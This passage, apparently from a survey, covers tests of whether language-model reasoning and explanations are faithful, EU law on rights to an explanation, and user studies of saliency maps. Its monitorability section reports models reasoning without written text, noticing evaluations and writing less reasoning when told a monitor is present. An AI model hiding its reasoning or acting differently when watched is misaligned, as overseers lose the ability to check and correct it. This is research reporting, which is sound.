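In their second experiment, they replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and reached 7.2%, the correct option. After they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

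The table gives results for four of the eight sets. The two middle columns show roughly the average share of answers that changed across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Text cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
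| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on the school science questions.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain of thought could help the model other than through its content. The extra text might give the model more room to compute, or its exact wording might carry information that a human reader would not notice. The model's accuracy did not improve when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and it stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning. These results count against both possibilities, at least for the model they tested.

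Larger models relied less on what they wrote. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion. On sums, reliance on the text also fell as the models grew, and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

 

An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model that gets 96% of school science questions right without any reasoning may still describe correctly why an answer is right, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful. A changed answer does not prove that the reasoning is faithful either. In the 3! example, the answer 3 may well depend on the written line "3! = 3", so that correcting the line would change the answer.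 The reasoning would then pass this test but fail the hint test. Lanham and colleagues had no independent knowledge of the model's reasoning, and they acknowledge that this leaves it unclear how much weight to give each experiment.

### Changing the question

Hints are artificial, and each one tests a single influence. Other researchers change the content of the question. Parcalabescu and Frank describe a test by Atanasova and colleagues in which a helper model inserts words that change the answer, and the explanation fails if it doesn't mention them. One weakness is that the new words may make the model give more weight to another part of the question, which then becomes the real cause of the change.

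*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, which is how much the model's answer changes when the researcher changes the concept. The second is the effect implied by the model's explanations, which is how likely they are to name the concept as an influence, counting explanations for both the original question and the changed versions. The more closely the two sets of numbers correspond, the more faithful the model is on that question.

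Suppose a language model assesses loan applications. Changing the applicant's age alters its answer in 40% of cases and changing her income does so in 5%, but its explanations cite income 90% of the time and age hardly ever. The model scores badly because its explanations cite the less influential factor more often. It loses marks both for hiding the influence of age and for exaggerating that of income, whereas a hint test would detect only an omission.

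### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of the tests they reviewed measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself. A model could pass even if it produced its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happened to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

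They ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, to see whether the tests at least agree with each other. The table gives the share of explanations that passed in one task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | An explanation passes if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
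| Hint added | Answer stays, or the text mentions the hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Words inserted in the question | Answer stays, or the text mentions the words | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Reasoning cut short | Answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistake added to reasoning | Answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reasoning reworded | Answer stays | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacts to changes in its input. It therefore looks perfectly faithful when a changed answer counts as a failure, and completely unfaithful when an unchanged answer does. The other two models also did little better than guessing on this task, so the spread in scores might be smaller for stronger models. But GPT-2's scores show that the same behavior can pass or fail depending only on how the researcher set up the test.

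Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which requires no changes to the question. It computes Shapley values for each word of the input twice, once for its effect on the answer and once for its average effect on the words of the explanation. After converting both sets into shares, it takes their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (|a| |e|)

Here a is the list of shares for the answer and e is the list for the explanation. Identical lists give a result of 1. If three words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, the result is 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46.

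They acknowledge that this too measures consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's workings. The measure also ignores what the explanation claims. If an explanation denied that the professor's opinion mattered, but both the explanation and the answer depended heavily on the word "professor", the score would be high.

The objection is stronger against some explanations than others. "I chose A because you suggested it" is a claim about what influenced the answer, and a researcher can check it by removing the suggestion. This test does more than compare the model with itself, because the suggestion has the same effect on the answer whatever explanation the model writes afterwards. "I multiplied 1 by 2 and then by 3" is a claim about internal steps, which no comparison of outputs can settle.

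### Predicting the model's other answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. The gains in prediction mentioned earlier come from this test.

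The paper compares a self-explanation to the simple model that LIME fits around one input, since both are useful if they match the black box on similar inputs. The test depends less on how a grader reads a sentence, because the observer's prediction is either right or wrong. But the result depends on which similar questions the researcher chooses. An explanation that leaves out the professor's opinion could still help the observer with questions that don't mention a professor. Self-explanations can therefore be informative on average and still leave out an influence that matters in a particular case, so the positive result is compatible with the low rates in some hint tests.

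### Visible reasoning in 2026

Developers now also use chains of thought to supervise AI agents, so they ask how much a reader can learn from the text about what a model is doing, which they call monitorability. It tests usefulness more than faithfulness, since the text only has to reveal what the reader is looking for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of evaluations for it and reported that reading the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs.

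*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six such evaluations. In some, the researchers add an influence such as a hint, and a second model has to detect it from the first model's reasoning without seeing the final answer. In another, the second model has to identify the theorems that the first one applied. The correct answers are known, but they cover only the particular facts being tested.

Researchers also track two abilities that should make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing anything down. The second, called controllability, is following instructions about what the written reasoning contains. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found controllability surprisingly low and considered this good news.

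By November the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning had worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability, and reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability. The researchers call unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as their intelligence increases. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and wants all leading developers to publish the relationship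 for their own models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, came to a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's tests. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

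When a model cannot solve a problem without writing, as with many of Lanham and colleagues' algebra questions, at least some of the work has to pass through the text. GPT-6 Astra can do much more of that work without writing, so one can less safely infer that its chain of thought contains the work. The result doesn't show that its written reasoning is false or omits important steps, because the test measured what the model can do without text, not how it uses text when it does write. The text remains informative for problems that still require long reasoning, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

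The proxies are also hard to measure. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models depended on which instruction the models had to follow and which evaluation measured monitorability. Test conditions can also affect the results. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. A rate measured in the laboratory may therefore not hold in ordinary use, even if everyone agrees on the grader.

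## Statutes and court rulings: what EU law asks of an explanation

A company in the European Union that rejects someone by computer may be legally required to give her an explanation. If she complains that the explanation is inadequate, a regulator or a judge has to decide, even though researchers have not agreed on how to grade explanations. The European Commission acknowledges in *AI Act*, its public guide to the newest of the relevant laws, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

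### The texts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person keeps the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

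Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, along with their significance and expected consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access to it. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which lists among the safeguards for such decisions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding.

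Two later laws use the word "explanation" in binding provisions: Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act, whose current text appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
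|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic, the risks and the effects on the decision |
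| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with effects the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these provisions names a metric, a threshold or an explanation method.

### The first debate

In 2016, before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the regulation would effectively create such a right. They relied on its phrase about meaningful information. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the prediction, which is possible only if a person can understand the trained model. They expected this requirement to be hard for industry but saw it as an opportunity for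 computer scientists to design understandable models.

Later that year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published online *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished a general account of how a system works from the reasons for a particular decision. A rejected applicant wants the reasons, but they found no binding article that entitles her to them. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but legislators dropped it from the binding text during the negotiations, apparently on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision has been made. Article 15 repeats their wording, including "envisaged consequences", which also refers to the future. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR provided only a right to be informed about the system.

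Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training. At a minimum, it must let her exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also pointed out that people can ask for access under Article 15 after a decision as well as before it. And they doubted that the system and the decision are so sharply separate, because someone who knows how a model works and what data went into it can work out why it gave its result.

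That last argument holds for the loan model, whose rule fits in two sentences, but not for black boxes, even one as small as the law-school network. The disagreement over general and individual explanations has practical consequences for these models.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale questioned whether the right would do much good even if it existed. They pointed out that it covers few of the algorithms that have caused public controversy, because people usually take some part in the decision. They also thought that someone who has been harmed generally wants action more than an explanation, and that few people have the time or expertise to pursue a company on their own. Where explanations could help, they preferred answering a particular person's question to describing the whole model. They suggested that auditors who examine a system's inputs and outputs might achieve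 more.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried to get past this dispute by proposing counterfactual explanations. They wanted companies to tell people what would have changed the result, whether or not the GDPR required it. A company could do this without explaining how the model works internally or revealing much about it, so it would have less reason to refuse. The three researchers accepted that such explanations do not provide the statistics needed to find out whether a model discriminates.

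### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first dealt with credit scores under Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, the main German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but refused to reveal which information it used and how it weighted that information, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

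On 7 December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score. The agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender would have to explain its decision without knowing the calculation.

The ruling settled who owes an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed requiring both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for the particular result. But Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that national courts often asked for less. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the weights that apply across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Courts also held that people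 need not receive enough information to recalculate their own score.

General weights can give an applicant the wrong idea about her own case. In one of Górski's examples, income accounts for half of a model's decisions overall, but a particular applicant fails because of her credit history. If she knew only the general weights, she would try to raise her income.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the controller must explain

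The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the content of an explanation on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not sufficiently explaining why it could not. When she sought to enforce that finding, another court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

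The Court answered that the controller must describe to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied", and that she should be able to tell from this description which of her data were used in the decision and how. *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), gives the formal ruling, which also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The ruling largely settles the earlier debate in favour of Selbst and Powles. It is also hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam court's view that general weights are enough, because they do not show how the controller used a particular person's data.

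The Court also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the same is true of a description of every step in the computation. No description of a model is more faithful than its complete formula, so if the formula fails as an explanation, faithfulness alone cannot satisfy the law and the controller has to simplify. The Court did not say how to decide what to leave out.

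Its one suggestion was that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the loan model shows why it could help. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is no more than 3 above the reference applicant's. The rejected applicant's score is 9.5 above, and no single change lowers it by more than 4, so she has to change at least two factors. If she corrects her utilization and her delinquency, her score falls to 2.5 above the reference and she qualifies. But if she corrects the delinquency and the recent inquiries, which have the two highest Shapley values, it falls only to 4 above and the lender rejects her again.

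Four of the six possible pairs of factors would get her the loan. A lender that mentions only one of these four pairs has given her a true and useful answer, but it has also chosen which of her characteristics to talk about, and it might well avoid a pair that would look bad in court.

Dun & Bradstreet's case also concerned trade secrets. If a controller believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a blanket rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

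This procedure matters for faithfulness because an authority that has the information can compare it with what the company told the customer, which the customer can't do herself. The proofs discussed earlier showed that outsiders who have only decisions and explanations may need an enormous number of cases to check the explanations. The opening of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects, but the formal ruling contains no test of accuracy. It requires disclosure to an authority only when the company invokes secrecy or other people's data, so it doesn't require disclosure from a company that willingly gives a simple but misleading explanation and invokes neither.

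### Which rights apply now

The credit directive's provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for member states to write them into national law. They cover more decisions than the GDPR does, because they apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. The consumer can also ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

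On a plain reading of the amended AI Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had given consumers that date in a manual. Shortly before it arrived, EU legislators postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the amendments do not change it.

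Article 86 may have little to apply to, however. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk. The regulation also amended Article 111(2), which now exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new starting date, unless their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exemption means that an employer using a recruitment system already on sale today does not yet have to explain anything under Article 86, and may never have to if the system stays the same.

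Article 86 also does not apply when another EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, which the credit directive covers. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets the exception as including the GDPR too. This leaves Article 86 covering mainly decisions in which a person takes part, such as a recruiter's choice from a computer-ranked shortlist.

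In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have taken it. It also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies might try to use such a rule against a rejected applicant who wants an explanation mainly as evidence for a lawsuit.

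### Faithful, contestable or justified

These texts can be read in three ways. An explanation might have to describe accurately what the model did, give the person what she needs to contest the decision, or show that the decision was justified.

The Court's words "actually applied" are the best evidence that EU law requires an explanation to be accurate. If the model ignored delinquencies, an explanation that lists one does not describe the procedure the controller actually applied, however convincing it sounds. But the wording does not settle researchers' disputes about what makes an explanation accurate. An explanation could list the factors the score depended on, or the factors that were enough to produce it. Both would describe the procedure actually applied, but in the loan model the two lists differ.

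The Court also said in its press release that the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision." This suggests judging explanations by whether the people who receive them can find errors and make a case. Accuracy would still matter under such a test. If a credit bureau has misreported an applicant's credit utilization, she can contest the decision effectively only if the explanation mentions utilization and the model really used it. If the explanation instead names a factor the model ignored, she will waste her complaint on that factor.

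BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 should also enable people to recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight or the use of biased data, so that they can complain to the authorities. It cites the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on the GDPR, on the grounds that both laws use the same wording, but the wording is only partly the same. The GDPR provision concerns the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's argument from purpose is stronger, because a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot tell that something went wrong.

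If BEUC is right, explanation methods such as SHAP or LIME can supply only part of what the law requires. A Shapley value of 2 for utilization does not show whether anyone checked the data or whether an employee had the authority to overrule the score. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on what companies must provide, and wants companies to offer explanations without being asked.

Górski rejects technical explanations as the standard. Researchers developed them for engineers who want to improve a model. When lawyers saw texts in which such methods had highlighted the decisive passages, they were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. A company that passes this material on to a customer formally complies with the law but tells her nothing she can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". She should instead get a justification consisting of the facts of her case, the relevant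 legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons that the law recognises, not to report which neurons fired while she was thinking about the case, and they can appeal if those reasons are bad. Górski adds that a judge who consults an expert cannot justify a ruling just by writing that the expert decided, and that a bank should not be able to justify its decisions just by citing a credit agency. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and could give little explanation beyond the computer's output.

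This is a good argument for requiring more than a technical explanation, but a weaker one for not requiring a technical explanation at all. An appeal court can often let a judgment stand if the written reasons are sound, whatever else went through the judge's mind, but in discrimination law the actual ground of the decision matters. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because her postcode is a good proxy for her ethnicity, and the bank gives a late payment as the reason. The late payment may be real, and many lenders might have rejected her for it, but that explanation hides what she would need to know to sue.

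Górski says that the right should cover technical explanations as well as legal justification, but the proposal does not reveal the model's exact workings and concentrates on its role in the lender's procedure. Under the proposal, language models could also write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against made-up facts. Such a text would probably be easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations fully applies to it.

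### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Companies that must comply with these laws want to know which explanation method to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to answer this in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. A legal expert on the team translated parts of the AI Act into properties that an explanation should have. The team then used the research literature to rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property.

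By their reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to name only features that influenced the output, to leave out only irrelevant ones, to stay similar for similar cases, and to be short. Each of these properties has a weight of 1. Resistance to deliberate manipulation has a weight of 0.5, because they consider it only partly required. They grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and calculated each group's score as

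group score = Σ (weight × rating / 5) / Σ (weight)

The overall score is the average of the three. Anchors, for example, got a 1 for stability and a 3 for resistance to manipulation, so their robustness is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33. The table shows this formula's results for four of the methods, including DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (shorter is better) | Overall |
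|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first because of its perfect rating for faithfulness, which is hard to defend. The rating implies that SHAP gives credit only to features that influenced the output. Yet in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example, the version of Shapley values used in SHAP's definition gave credit to seven variables that the model ignored. In the loan model, SHAP's top two factors are not the ones whose correction would help the applicant most. Rating SHAP 3 on both faithfulness properties would give it an overall score of 0.67, about the same as anchors and DiCE.

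Sovrano and colleagues changed each legal weight by up to 0.2 and found that the methods stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore holds if the lawyers misjudged the importance of a property by that much, but this check does not test for errors in the ratings themselves. The ratings began as suggestions from ChatGPT, all of which the team later revised. Sovrano and colleagues say they used expert ratings because there are no general quantitative metrics for these properties that work across methods. They present the scores as help in choosing a method, not as proof that a company has complied with the law.

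Their reading of Article 86 is also open to dispute, because it makes faithfulness mandatory when the article mentions only clear and meaningful explanations. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling would somewhat support their reading if courts applied it to the AI Act as well as the GDPR, as BEUC hopes. Górski would presumably answer that an explanation with a perfect score on all these properties still would not tell a customer whether the bank was entitled to reject her.

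### Explanations from an interested party

Whichever standard a court adopts, the company that made the decision usually writes the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues considered this the decisive problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argued that a developer debugging her own model wants the explanation to be right, and can try another if it misleads her. But a bank explaining a rejection has an interest in avoiding complaints and lawsuits, so it wants something different from the explanation than the rejected applicant does.

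Explanation methods give conflicting results, and each has settings that change its output, such as the choice of reference applicant. As long as nobody can establish which result is correct, the bank can, without lying, try several combinations and send the customer whichever looks best. Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations are therefore unsuitable for achieving the law's aims. An authority with full access to the model could test it directly for discrimination and would then hardly need the bank's explanation.

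The rejected loan applicant could easily be in this position. Suppose that a short credit history counts mostly against recent immigrants, and the lender fears a discrimination claim. Short history is one of the top two factors when the lender resets each factor on its own, but not when it uses Shapley values. If the lender is allowed to name just two factors, it can therefore choose the Shapley ranking and leave out short history.

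The conclusion of Bordt and colleagues is too sweeping if the law requires explanations only to help people find errors in their data, because a bank often has no reason to hide those. It is much harder to dispute when the explanation might serve as evidence against the company that supplies it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, three years later, helps somewhat, since a company can no longer keep an explanation from everyone by calling it a trade secret. But a customer still has to suspect that something is wrong before she complains, and the company can choose an explanation that makes her less likely to suspect it.

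The cryptographic proofs described earlier would let her verify that the bank ran the method it claims, but not that it chose the method honestly. A regulator could remove that choice by requiring all lenders to use the same method, reference applicant and way of dividing joint effects. The resulting list would still be a poor guide for some applicants, but the lender could not select it to suit itself.

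## Experiments with users: whether explanations help people predict and decide

Some researchers want to evaluate explanation methods by giving people explanations and measuring whether they do a task better, rather than by scoring how closely the explanations match the model. A rejected loan applicant can judge a lender's explanation in much the same way. She usually can't tell whether it is accurate, but she can find out whether it helps her get the next loan.

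Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out an early version of this proposal in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that people need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postcode needs none, because engineers can test it thoroughly. But nobody can list every way a loan model might discriminate, so someone has to look at its reasons. Explanations therefore serve a further goal, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test them against it. They distinguished three levels of evaluation.

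| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | People predict a model's output from the input and an explanation |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formula that stands in for a human test | A program counts how many features an explanation uses |

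Faithfulness metrics belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such formulas were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. They said it was an open question which formulas and simplified tasks predict success in which real tasks. They suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for what similar rows have in common, such as time pressure or the user's expertise. Filling even one cell would require an experiment in a real application, which they admitted would be expensive.

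*Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a routine for testing whether explanations are useful. Researchers first define a concrete use with the people who have the problem. They then compare explanation methods with alternatives that involve no explanation, starting with tests that need few resources and ending with tests on real users. On this view, an explanation method is a diagnostic tool like an X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone but not everything about a patient's health. A saliency map might likewise reveal one kind of error and be useless for others, and researchers can't know which errors it reveals until they test it for a stated purpose.

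Some sceptics doubt that explanations are worth much effort. They point out that what satisfies people depends on who they are. One person may want to read the clinical trials before accepting that a vaccine is safe, while another will accept it only from someone they already trust. The sceptics also think accuracy should come first. Suppose a model detects cancerous cells from two protein clusters, one ugly and one harmless-looking, and relies slightly more on the harmless-looking one because it is slightly more reliable. Making the model rely on the ugly one instead might please doctors, but it would miss more cancers. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied people are with them, but it doesn't count against measuring what people achieve with them.

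### Predicting the model

One simple use of an explanation is to predict what the model will do next, and a test of this is known as simulatability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) automated this test by turning the explanation itself into a predictor.

They compared four methods on tables of data. Two of the methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), draw a curve for each feature that shows how the model's prediction changes on average with that feature's value. SHAP and LIME give numbers for individual cases instead. To get a curve from these, Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases by the feature's value, divided them into 20 groups of roughly equal size, and averaged the attributions in each group. (LIME gives slopes, so they first multiplied each slope by the feature's distance from its average.)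 To predict a new case, they read off the height of every curve and added the heights up:

g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ)

Here cⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the curve for feature j at this case's value. Only the constant, which sets the average level, is adjustable, so the predictor cannot learn anything that the explanation leaves out.

The table gives two scores on new cases. R² measures how closely the predictor matches the black box, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output. For datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, AUC measures how well the predictor separates the actual outcomes. It is the probability that the predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

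| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC for the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| From ALE | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| From PDP | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| From LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |
| Linear model, no explanation | – | 0.883 |
| The black boxes themselves | – | 0.917 |

These are averages over four kinds of model and, for R², 13 real datasets. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the R² for SHAP fell to −0.416, so the score depends on what the explanation contains. LIME's low R² is largely due to the scale of its curves, and it rose to 0.762 when they rescaled each curve to fit the black box. The ranking also depends on the data, as PDP narrowly beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent features.

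The second column is less informative about the explanations. An ordinary linear model that had no access to the black box or its explanations scored 0.883, higher than the predictors from ALE and LIME. A predictor can therefore predict the outcome well without containing any information about the black box.

A sum of separate curves also can't reproduce interactions, such as the one in the loan model. Adding up forty curves is easy for a computer but not for a person. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their score measures how much information an explanation contains, not whether anyone can understand it.

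In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this kind of test on 1,150 people. Each participant saw five images with the model's prediction for each, and most also saw a saliency map for each image. They then had to predict the model's answers for seven new images, without any maps. Everyone did this three times. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could simply give away the model's answer, for instance by highlighting the left side for one class and the right side for the other. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as

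Utility = (accuracy after training with maps) / (accuracy after training without maps)

combined over the three rounds, so anything above 1 means that the maps helped. They used three tasks. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. As a control, some participants got maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model.

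| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no map.)

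In the last round of the husky task, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the model's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who trained without maps. No method helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and among the most useful for leaves.

Colin and colleagues then found that a common faithfulness metric, based on removing the pixels an explanation ranks as most important, would not have predicted these results. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the first two tasks were among those with the best faithfulness scores. The comparison covers only six methods, and removal metrics have problems of their own, so the metric may not have measured faithfulness at all. The result therefore doesn't show that people are better off with inaccurate explanations. But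 a developer who chooses a method because it scores well on this metric has little reason to expect it to help users.

The researchers suspect that the maps failed on foxes because a map shows which areas of an image the model uses but not which features in those areas matter. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to their shape or, if it did, to which shape. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike.

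### Reviewing suspicious purchases

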